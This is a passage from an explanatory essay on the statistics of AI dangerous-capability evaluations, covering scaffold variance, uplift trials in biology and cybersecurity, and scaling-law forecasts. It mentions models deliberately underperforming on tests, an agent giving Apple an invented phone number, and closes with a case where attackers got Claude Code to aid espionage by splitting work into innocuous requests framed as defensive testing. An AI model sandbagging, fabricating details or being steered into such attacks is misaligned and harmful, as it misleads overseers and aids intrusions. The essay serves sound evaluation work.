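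Spreading the tasks over different benchmarks was more useful. With the same number of tasks, the projected reliability was 0.44 for a single benchmark and 0.75 for all nine. The full set of evaluations cost over $47,000, and Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks per benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 for $8,144. Sampling from all nine benchmarks suits a claim about agents' general ability. An evaluator concerned with hacking would gain little from a customer-service benchmark, but could combine several cyber suites with different kinds of target.

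Other data suggest a much smaller role for scaffolds. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) tested three models with each of two scaffolds in eight scientific domains, using more than 25,000 runs. In their statistical analysis, the AI models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the scientific task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. Hardy and colleagues, by contrast, estimated almost equal standard deviations for models and scaffolds across the nine benchmarks (0.78 and 0.79 on the log-odds scale), though the true value for scaffolds could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 1.74.

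The studies' results probably differ because they compared different models and scaffolds. Ríos-García and colleagues used two fairly similar general-purpose scaffolds and three models of very different strength, including the older GPT-4o. The leaderboard mostly compares general-purpose scaffolds with ones built for a particular benchmark, and many of its models are close in ability. A variance component describes only the models and scaffolds in the experiment, so an evaluator cannot use the 1.5% figure to argue that scaffolds hardly matter for a new model on a hacking test.

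### When the question is a threshold

A capability threshold concerns the level a model has reached, whatever its rank. If the chosen tasks are unusually easy, every model scores too high. The order of the models stays the same, but some may appear to cross a threshold that they have not reached. The separate effects of tasks and scaffolds therefore become errors:

*error variance of the level = (task + task × model) ÷ number of tasks + (scaffold + model × scaffold) ÷ number of scaffolds + (task × scaffold + residual) ÷ (number of tasks × number of scaffolds)*

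Suppose the earlier example also has variances of 5.0 for tasks, 0.6 for scaffolds and 1.0 for task × scaffold, close to the leaderboard estimates. With 50 tasks and two scaffolds, the error variance rises from 0.29 to 0.70, and the reliability falls from 0.77 to 0.59. Using six scaffolds would bring the reliability back to 0.77.

Hardy and colleagues calculated this absolute reliability directly from percentage scores. On all nine benchmarks it was lower than the reliability of the ranking, and on several it was near zero. They concluded that the data could not support any reliable absolute scores.

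Reliability isn't the best measure for a decision about one model, however, because it compares the error with the differences between models. If the next generation of models is more alike, reliability falls even though the error in each model's score stays the same. A decision about a threshold depends on how large the error is compared with the model's distance from that threshold. In the example, scaffolds alone contribute an error variance of 1.1 ÷ 2, or a standard deviation of 0.74. On a task that a model would complete half the time with an average scaffold, a shift of one standard deviation changes the success rate to 32% or 68%.

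For misuse, the average success rate over scaffolds is the wrong quantity to estimate, however precisely it is measured, because an attacker can try several scaffolds and keep the best. If a model succeeds 20%, 30% and 70% of the time with three scaffolds, its average is 40%, but an attacker who tries all three gets 70%. Suppose scaffold effects in the example follow a normal distribution, with a variance of 1.1 once the model × scaffold term is included. On the task with an average rate of 50%, an attacker would succeed about 64% of the time with the best of two random scaffolds, 79% with the best of six, and 88% with the best of 20. These figures depend heavily on the assumed distribution, and a skilled attacker would improve a scaffold rather than pick one at random.

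An attacker may also use a different scaffold for each task. Hardy and colleagues found an 84% probability that success on particular tasks varied more between scaffolds than between models, although no scaffold was uniformly better. If two scaffolds each solve 40% of tasks but have only half of those in common, an attacker who tries both can solve 60%. Evaluators should therefore report the share of tasks that at least one scaffold solved, as well as each scaffold's result.

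The best observed score is biased upward, because the top scaffold may have scored well partly by chance. If six scaffolds are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 7 points, the highest score will be about 9 points too high on average. An evaluator can avoid this bias by choosing the best scaffold on one set of tasks and measuring it on another. The corrected score still covers only the scaffolds that somebody tried.

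### Estimating the components from little data

Dangerous-capability suites are much smaller than public leaderboards. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes a method from the AI Security Institute designed to work with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. It uses multilevel Bayesian models, which represent how attempts are nested within tasks, tasks within subdomains, and subdomains within domains.

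The method relies on partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has less data. In a simple version:

*pooled estimate = w × group's own score + (1 − w) × overall average*

*w = variance between groups ÷ (variance between groups + variance of the group's own score)*

Suppose a model scores 40% overall but solves four of five tasks that involve breaking encryption. If success rates vary between task groups with a standard deviation of 15 points, w is about 0.32 and the pooled estimate for the encryption tasks is 53%. If the model solved 40 of 50 such tasks, the pooled estimate would be 73%. Pooling reduces false alarms from a few lucky results, but it can also hide a real specialist ability. When one unusual skill would be enough to cause harm, the evaluator should also report the unpooled score and run more tasks that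 test that skill.

A Bayesian model also gives the probability that an AI model has crossed a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues use the example of a threshold at 25% correct, where few people would call a score of 24.9% harmless and 25.1% dangerous. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, three successes in ten independent attempts give a 71% probability that the true rate is above 25%. Two successes give a 46% probability, even though the observed rate of 20% is below the threshold. The developer still has to decide what probability is high enough to act on.

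Item response models can also separate the contributions of model and scaffold. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, treat an agent's ability as a sum:

*log-odds of success = ability of the model + ability of the scaffold − difficulty of the task*

The method can link leaderboards that have few complete agents in common, because the same models and scaffolds often appear separately on both. It can also predict how a new pairing of model and scaffold will do on each task, provided the data include that model and that scaffold in other pairings. In tests on two coding benchmarks, its predictions beat a simple baseline. It cannot handle an agent whose model is undisclosed or a scaffold absent from the data.

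The formula has no interaction term, so a good scaffold adds the same amount to every model's log-odds. If it raises one model from 20% to 40%, it must raise another from 60% to 80%. The formula therefore cannot reproduce Gringras's result, where one scaffold helped Llama 4 and hurt Opus 4.6. It could miss such interactions and still predict well overall, since much of its predictive power may come from its estimates of task difficulty. The formula can help evaluators decide which pairings of model and scaffold to test, but it is a poor substitute for testing the pairing of interest.

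All these methods need enough models, scaffolds and tasks to estimate how much each varies. Gringras calculated a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 for a combined safety score over four scaffolds and four benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The coefficient means the same as the reliability in the earlier formula, so the data are consistent with anything from a worthless ranking to a very good one.

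The interval is so wide mainly because only five models had complete data. With five values from a normal distribution, the true variance could plausibly be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. The coefficient also changed with the analysis, to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include the sixth model, and zero before Gringras excluded faulty records. He concludes that developers should not base deployment decisions on the combined score. I agree, but because the coefficient is so uncertain, not because the estimate of 0.25 is low.

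### Running the same inputs through every design

A risk estimate depends on both the design of the evaluation and inputs such as the number of attackers. The law of total variance separates the two:

*total variance = average variance within designs + variance of the designs' averages*

To separate the two effects, an analyst draws a complete set of input values at random and calculates the risk from that set under every defensible design. After several thousand repetitions, the spread of results within each design shows the effect of the inputs, and the differences among the designs' averages show the effect of the design.

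Suppose three equally weighted designs give typical risk estimates of $1 million, $3.2 million and $10 million of harm a year. In units of $1 million a year, their average log10 risks are 0, 0.5 and 1. Within each design, uncertain inputs give the log10 risk a standard deviation of 0.4, or a factor of about 2.5.

- **Within designs:** 0.4² = 0.160
- **Between designs:** (0.5² + 0² + 0.5²) ÷ 3 = 0.167
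- **Total:** 0.327, of which design explains 51%

The 51% is a sensitivity index like those in the cyber risk models, with the choice of design as the uncertain factor. If better data halved the standard deviation from the inputs, from 0.4 to 0.2, the total standard deviation would fall only from 0.57 to 0.45. An analyst who used only one design would report that uncertainty had halved.

Using the same draws in every design also lets the analyst measure interactions between design and inputs. For example, the number of tokens attackers can afford matters more in a design that measures success at several budgets than in one with a single fixed budget. The analyst first averages the three designs' results for each draw. If these averages have a standard deviation of 0.3, the inputs' own effect has a variance of 0.09, and the remaining 0.07 of the within-design variance comes from interactions.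 Design then accounts for 51% of the total variance by itself and 72% when its interactions with the inputs are included.

The percentages also depend on the scale. If log risk is normally distributed within each design, design explains 51% of the variance in log risk but only 23% of the variance in dollars, because a few very high draws dominate the dollar figures. The logarithmic scale is better for judging how many times too high or too low an estimate could be, while dollars are better for comparing expected losses with the cost of a safeguard.

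### Choosing and weighting the designs

The 51% also depends on which designs the analyst includes and how much weight each gets. Adding a fourth design with an average log10 risk of 2 would raise design's share to 77%. Keeping the original three but giving 80% of the weight to the lowest and 10% to each of the others would reduce it to 39%. A developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to leave out designs that produce high estimates, and a critic may have the opposite incentive.

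One safeguard is to write down the designs and weights before anyone sees the results. Outside reviewers could add designs, and both they and the evaluator would have to give reasons for excluding one. All the designs should estimate the same quantity. Counting completed steps measures something different from counting completed attacks, so averaging their results would give a number that measures neither. The evaluator should settle such differences by stating which quantity the designs are meant to estimate (the estimand).

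Multiverse analysis runs every defensible combination of analytic choices and shows all the results. A specification curve is a version that orders them by size. Gringras listed 29 kinds of choice in advance and planned between 1,000 and 2,000 combinations, but ran a main set of 18 and an exploratory set of 384. Map-reduce had a significant effect in all 18. The results were much less stable for another scaffold, in which a critic reviews the model's answer. It lowered safety scores by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but significantly improved them in 74.2% of the exploratory combinations.

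The 74% is not the probability that the critic helps, because many combinations share nearly all their data and assumptions, and listing more variants of one choice gives that choice more influence over the percentage. The curve is better evidence about which choices change the conclusion. Scoring was one such choice in Gringras's work. An earlier version of the study detected refusals by matching text patterns, which would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

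Model averaging combines the designs into one distribution. In Bayesian model averaging, each statistical model's weight is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability it assigned to the observed data. If two models start with equal weight and one assigned the data a probability 7.4 times as high, their weights become 88% and 12%. A related method, stacking, chooses the weights with which the combined models best predict results left out of the fitting.

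These methods can weight statistical models that predict the same data, such as alternative curves fitted to the same task results. Sometimes the data barely distinguish the models, as when METR's alternative curves predicted held-out results about equally well but gave noticeably different time horizons. For many design choices, though, the alternatives don't predict a common set of results. No data can show whether cheating should count as failure, because that depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Weighting a laboratory exercise against a written test would require evidence about real attacks.

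Averaging can also hide a disagreement that matters to the decision. In the three-design example, suppose a developer will accept at most a 5% probability that expected harm exceeds $10 million a year. The probabilities under the three designs are about 0.6%, 11% and 50%, which average 20%. The average is above 5%, but a reader also needs to know that the probability under one design is well below it. If the harm threshold were $100 million, the probability would be below 1% under every design, so the decision would be the same whatever weights the designs were given.

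### What the data cannot separate

An experiment cannot separate the effects of two factors that always change together. Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the sycophancy questions, the models gave non-sycophantic answers 33.7% of the time in multiple-choice form and 53.3% in open-ended form. But a program read the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge graded the open-ended ones, so the gap combines the effects of format and scoring. Having the judge grade both sets would help separate them.

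A scaffold changes several things at once. Map-reduce lowered scores on two multiple-choice benchmarks, but it also removed the answer options from most of the partial questions, so Gringras tested a version that restored them. Without such variants, an evaluator can measure the scaffold's total effect but cannot tell which change caused it.

Gaps in the data also make effects hard to separate. On the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues studied, 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on only one benchmark, so it is hard to distinguish their general effects from how well they suit that benchmark. The estimates therefore rely on the two scaffolds that appeared on more than one benchmark, and on the assumption that the others vary in a similar way. The leaderboard also rarely repeated the same combination of task, model and scaffold, so chance variation between attempts is mixed with any tendency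 of a model to do unusually well on one task with one scaffold. Evaluators who choose their own design can separate the two by planning at least two attempts at each combination.

Crossed experiments and the law of total variance cannot measure the effect of a factor that never varies. No attempt at The Last Ones faced active defenders, so defenders contribute nothing to the variance of its results, however much they would reduce an attacker's chance of success on a real network.

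## What controlled trials with people can constrain

In many threat models, the danger comes from a person who follows a model's advice, but an evaluation that runs the model on its own doesn't include that person. Uplift is how much more people achieve with a model than without it. Researchers can measure it by giving some people access to a model, withholding it from others, and comparing how many succeed.

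### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers in a threat model, such as novices with no laboratory training. They randomly assign each person to a group with access to AI models or a control group without it. Any other difference between the groups is then due to chance, which the confidence interval accounts for.

The control group needs the resources that an attacker without AI would have, such as search engines, textbooks and instructional videos. Without them, the group would do worse and the uplift from AI would look too large. Researchers should also define success before the trial starts, and the people who check the results should not know which group produced them.

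The usual summary of a trial's results is the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. In a risk model like SaferAI's, this ratio can replace the experts' estimates of how much AI raises an attack's probability of success. In the earlier example, attackers succeeded 5% of the time and caused expected harm of $10 million a year. A risk ratio of 1.4 would raise those figures to 7% and $14 million. The trial gives no evidence about the number of attackers, how often they try or how much damage a success causes.

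### A trial in a physical laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in biology. The 153 participants, recruited around Boston, were mostly undergraduates and had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Between June and August 2025, they worked alone in a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

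The trial had five tasks: using a pipette accurately, growing human cells, assembling two pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, which models the main steps of making a virus from its genetic code. Both groups could use the internet but could not ask anyone for help. The 77 people in the AI group could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

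The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. This blinding is more important because the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, helped to fund the trial. The researchers also lowered the threshold for success at virus production after the trial, but they did so before they knew who had been in which group, which protected the results from bias.

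Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it.

| Outcome | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
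| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture came closest, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant (80% against 63%). But that comparison excludes people who dropped out, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

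The interval for the core sequence excludes an increase of more than about 2.6-fold, but not a doubling. In its article *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, which ran the trial, takes the result as some assurance that there was no large effect. This is fair if "large" means tripling the success rate. In the $10 million example, however, the ratios in this interval correspond to annual harm of between $2.4 million and $26 million.

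Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, but the trial does not rule out their predicted ratio of 2.25 between the two rates.

### How many participants a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will give a statistically significant result if the effect is real. For 80% power in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

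*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²*

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. If AI raises the rate from 5% to 10%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test because they were looking only for an increase. Such a test would need about 340 people per group.

The trial's planned size of about 75 people per group was based on the expectation that AI would raise the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%. At the observed success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%. Even a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%, had a 73% chance of being detected. A trial of the same length with 430 people per group would take more than 130,000 hours of participants'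 time.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that missing a dangerous increase is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend 95% power to detect the smallest increase that would matter for safety, such as a fivefold increase. From a baseline rate of 5%, detecting a fivefold increase at that power takes about 76 people per group, so Hong's trial was about the right size for that. Detecting a doubling would take more than 700 per group.

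They also recommend equivalence tests, in which researchers must show that the effect is smaller than a limit set in advance. This is a better standard than finding no significant difference, but it requires many participants when success is rare. If AI had no effect on a 5% success rate, researchers would need about 490 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate with one-sided 95% confidence.

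### Learning more from the same participants

When few people finish a task, researchers can learn more by measuring how far each person got. Raising the success rate from 5% to 10% multiplies the odds of success by 2.1. If AI has the same effect on the odds of reaching an earlier step, and half the control group reaches that step, the rate rises from 50% to 68%. A trial with about 115 people per group could detect that increase, compared with about 430 per group for the increase in final success.

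Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the control group on 21 of the 22 steps. They then fitted each task with an ordinal model, which assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. The probability that this factor was above 1 ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

This assumption looks doubtful for DNA assembly. The AI group was ahead at the milestone of one nearly correct piece of DNA (29% against 24%) but behind at the end (16% against 18%). People with AI also requested materials sooner, but they requested the correct ones at about the same rate as the control group, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. Any request for materials counted as a step, so some of the measured progress may have been people requesting the wrong materials sooner.

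A second way to gain information is to combine the tasks. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model to all five:

*log-odds of success = ease of the task + participant's skill + effect of AI on that task*

The model uses partial pooling, so it moves each task's estimated effect towards the others. For a new task of the same general kind, it estimates a risk ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the ratio is above 1.

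The model estimated a risk ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The estimate was higher because the better results on individual tasks outweighed a difference of one person in the final count. Giving them that much weight is reasonable if AI helps with all the tasks in similar ways, but five tasks are too few to test that assumption well. A version of the model that treated the effects on different tasks as unrelated predicted the data almost as accurately.

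Multiplying the estimate of 1.42 across an attack's steps would also overstate the effect. Three steps would give a ratio of 2.9, more than twice the model's estimate for the three-task sequence. The same skilled people tend to succeed at every task, so helping them with one adds less to the number who finish the sequence than multiplication implies.

### Other trials in biology and cybersecurity

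Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task was to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. Chance alone would give the AI group at least three of the four successes 26% of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group and three in the internet group had finished, and laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three and two of them, respectively. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which could hide uplift.

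Computer-based tests gave much larger effects. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. AI access raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the accuracies is closer to 3.5. Ten people answered all the short questions, alternating between working with and without AI, so the result depends heavily on how typical they were. Some participants also had experience testing models and writing prompts.

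The AI Security Institute found a similarly large effect on written work. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those with only the internet, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

Developers have published less about their trials. Vaccaro and colleagues compiled the results and calculated each ratio from average performance with and without AI:

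| Anthropic model | Task | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first test | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | 2.1 (significant) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, later test | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | 1.5 (not significant) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Plan to acquire a bioweapon | 2.5 (significant) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Reconstruct a virus | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Reconstruct a virus | 1.97 |

They found no sample sizes for any of these tests. The two results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet show how much the ratio can change between tests of the same model on the same kind of task. Two older trials with stated sample sizes found no significant effect. OpenAI's trial, with 100 participants, gave a ratio of 1.15, and a trial with 15 teams planning biological attacks gave 0.94.

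Vaccaro and colleagues recommend the ratio partly because researchers can compare it across different measures of performance. That seems too optimistic, because doubling a plan's score on a marking scheme does not mean that twice as many people could carry it out. They also propose treating an infinite ratio, where nobody succeeds without AI, as a sign of a new capability. But if 1% of people could succeed unaided, a control group of 76 would have no successes 47% of the time, and a single success with AI would then make the ratio infinite.

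In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute commissioned a randomised trial of 157 people to study attackers below expert level. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026, according to RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. RAND later said that the uplift was statistically insignificant and that participants almost never succeeded at the harder challenges, even with AI.

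### Whether benchmark scores predicted uplift

Hong and colleagues chose models for their high scores on biology benchmarks. On one of these, the Virology Capabilities Test, the leading model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Novices who used the models in the laboratory gained nothing close to that advantage.

The benchmark was better at predicting uplift on its own questions. In Zhang's study, AI raised novices' scores on the same virology test from 5% to 28%, above the experts' 22%. Benchmarks may therefore predict how well people answer written questions with AI, but not how well they handle cells and equipment. Both groups in Hong's trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show physical technique better.

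Even on written tests, a model's own score did not reliably predict how well novices would do with it. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49%, while novices using them scored 25%. On a general exam, novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%, although some participants had found the exam questions online. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model alone as a third condition in every trial, to show whether people improve on the model's answers or fail to make full use of them.

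Uplift also depends on what resources the control group has. In a long virology design task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the key scientific paper, and the group without AI scored slightly higher (58% vs. 53%). A model's benchmark score does not reflect how easily people could find the same information elsewhere.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict the uplift from new models:

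*predicted uplift = sum over benchmarks of (weight × benchmark score)*

This would be much faster than a new trial, but their review contains only nine numerical ratios, from five studies with different tasks and participants. A formula that uses several benchmarks could fit those nine ratios closely and still predict the next one poorly.

### From participants to attackers

Models can improve faster than researchers can complete a trial. In June 2026, five months after its cyber trial ended, RAND concluded that the AI agents available in April had made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely accessible, even to people without special expertise. The trial's result still applies to the 2025 models, but it is no longer a sound basis for decisions about new models.

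Defenders of trials accept this and propose using them to calibrate faster tests. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest using a few large trials to identify where AI helps people, then building benchmarks around those points. Vaccaro and colleagues would reserve new trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift exceeds a set limit. Critics see trials as too slow, but Active Site argues for continued laboratory measurement because laboratory results differed so much from digital benchmarks.

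Participants also differ from real attackers, who may be more skilled or more determined and may have longer than eight weeks. The risk ratio from a trial cannot hold in general for people with different success rates, although researchers sometimes assume that it does. If trained biologists succeed 60% of the time without AI, no model can raise their success rate by more than a factor of 1.67.

Inexperience with AI may have reduced the uplift. Hong's participants had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues counter that people who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. This is weak evidence, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help, and the interval around the estimate included more than a doubling of the odds of success. Randomly assigning some participants to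 extensive training would test this more directly, but it would require another group. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that researchers should not design uplift studies around statistical tests, because people and circumstances vary too much. They would rather record in detail how people use a model and where they go wrong. In their preparatory work, for example, a model repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Even ten participants can provide such observations, which can explain why AI helps or fails but cannot put an upper limit on uplift.

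All these trials use safe proxy tasks in place of dangerous ones. Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA assembly, and did not require participants to combine the steps into one project. AI could help either more or less with the missing parts than with the tested ones.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose rating tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking how well uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. They suggest in one place that a proxy should explain at least 25% of the variance in the target, but elsewhere they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only 6% and would reduce the standard deviation of the prediction error by about 3%. Even the stricter standard allows 75% of the variance to go unexplained. Researchers can run this check only on tasks safe enough to test, so they would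 still have to extrapolate to a real attack.

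## What observational data can constrain

In a trial, researchers control who gets access to a model, but they have to use safe tasks and can usually afford a few hundred participants at most. Observational data are records of what models and people do when no researcher assigns them to groups. They include many models' scores on the same tests, agents' results on real work, and reports of misuse. These data are more plentiful, and some come from real attacks, but they lack a control group, and nobody knows how many incidents go unrecorded.

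### Predicting a score from general ability

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, predicted language models' scores on difficult tests from their scores on simpler ones. They collected results for 77 models from 21 families on benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so a few underlying abilities can summarise the results. One general ability explained nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which mainly reflect reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%. The prediction for a new test is then:

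*log-odds of predicted score = a + b₁ × general ability + b₂ × reasoning + b₃ × programming*

The analyst fits a and the three weights to the scores of models already evaluated on the test. Ruan and colleagues call this an observational scaling law. Ordinary scaling laws predict performance from the computing power used in training, but developers often keep that figure secret, and some developers train more capable models with the same computing power.

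Ruan and colleagues fitted their laws to weaker models and checked the predictions on stronger ones. On two benchmarks for AI agents, they accurately predicted the scores of the best models, including GPT-4, from those of much weaker ones. They also published predictions in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models, again with good results. But the agent test covered very few strong models, and none of the benchmarks measured dangerous capabilities.

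An evaluator could use such a law to check for weak elicitation. Suppose a new model's general results predict a score of 60% on a hacking suite, and past predictions have had a standard error of 0.5 in log-odds. The 95% range for the score is 36% to 80%, or about 32% to 83% after including the sampling error from one attempt at each of 40 independent tasks. A score of 20% would be well below both ranges, so the evaluator should look for a broken tool, refusals or deliberate underperformance before concluding that the model is bad at hacking. The weakness could also be real, for example if the developer had removed the relevant material from the training data.

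To fit the scaling law, the evaluator would first have to run the hacking suite on older models. Ruan and colleagues found that predictions from 12 well-chosen models were nearly as accurate as predictions from 47. Every model tested should have the same token budget, because larger budgets raise scores.

Comparing a new model's score with the predicted score shows whether the evaluator has elicited the new model about as well as the 12 older ones. It cannot put an upper limit on the elicitation gap. If the same poor scaffold held back all the older models, a new model tested with that scaffold could score exactly as predicted and still be far below its best.

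### Extrapolating a trend over time

A simpler forecast uses only release dates. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. At the first rate, task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second, 5.9-fold, so the forecast for a year's growth roughly doubled within three months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

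The Institute checked how much its estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time depended on any one model. Leaving out each model in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months, or growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. This is a useful check on the past trend, but it does not account for a change of pace, because every version of the fit assumes a constant doubling time.

It is also hard to tell how far the two newest models exceeded the trend, because they succeeded almost every time on the six longest tasks. The Institute therefore does not know whether they represent a faster trend or an isolated jump. Such jumps do not always coincide with a release, since a later version of Mythos Preview did noticeably better than the first.

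Other data support rapid growth but not a precise rate. The Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's software results, using the same 80% reliability level. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, tested cyber capabilities with ten professional security experts and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Doubling times of 4.2 to 5.7 months imply growth by a factor of about 4 to 7 a year.

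Evaluators can therefore use a trend to estimate how long the tasks in next year's suite should be, and to form a rough expectation to compare a new result with. But a trend is a poor substitute for testing the model, particularly near a capability threshold, where a twofold error could change the decision.

### Comparing benchmark success with real work

Evaluators also need to know what a test score means outside the test. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by five AI models. SWE-bench Verified, the general programming benchmark, counts a change as successful if it passes automated tests. The maintainers judged whether they would accept each change into the project, without knowing whether a person or an AI model had written it.

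Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that the models' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below their automated score (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after the adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

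METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and could not respond to the reviewer, whereas a human programmer usually can. Better prompts might fix many of the problems.

Subtracting 24 points from a hacking score would also be wrong. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, which wouldn't matter to an attacker whose exploit worked. They rejected others that passed the tests without solving the problem or that broke something else, and similar failures could matter in an attack. The study gives evaluators a method for checking their scores against expert judgement, but its numerical result applies only to software maintenance.

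Benchmarks can also make models look less capable than they are. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that an agent may fail because of a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, even though it could do the rest of the task. They propose open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent a few long, realistic tasks, let people help with incidental obstacles, and study the transcript in detail. For their first test, they asked Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store.

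The agent took about 45 minutes to build and submit a breathing-exercise app, which Apple approved ten days later. People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once after the agent lost track of login details it already had. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 paid for building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review.

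The transcript showed that the agent had given Apple an invented phone number, which a record of only success or failure would have left out. The app also had a sound switch that did nothing. An evaluator would need to decide in advance whether such faults count against success.

One completed run shows that the task is possible, but it is weak evidence about reliability. With one success in one attempt, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the success rate is 5%. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend reporting success rates over repeated attempts or for a given budget where possible. Their method is better suited to finding out whether a long attack is feasible than to estimating how often an attacker would succeed. It is especially useful when benchmark failures seem to come from incidental obstacles.

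Records of real use do not show what would have happened without AI. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff. An AI judge estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with the time people actually spent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5-fold to 13-fold. The result was imprecise despite the thousands of transcripts because the time without AI was itself an estimate.

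METR explored this method because its randomised trial of software developers had become unreliable. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. The trial therefore probably underestimated the speedup from AI. Transcripts avoid that problem, but the seven staff members may differ from other users, and the transcripts contain nothing that could verify the judge's estimates.

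### What one confirmed attack can establish

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and that Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The attackers built a scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and divided the work into requests that looked harmless on their own. They told Claude it was doing defensive security testing.

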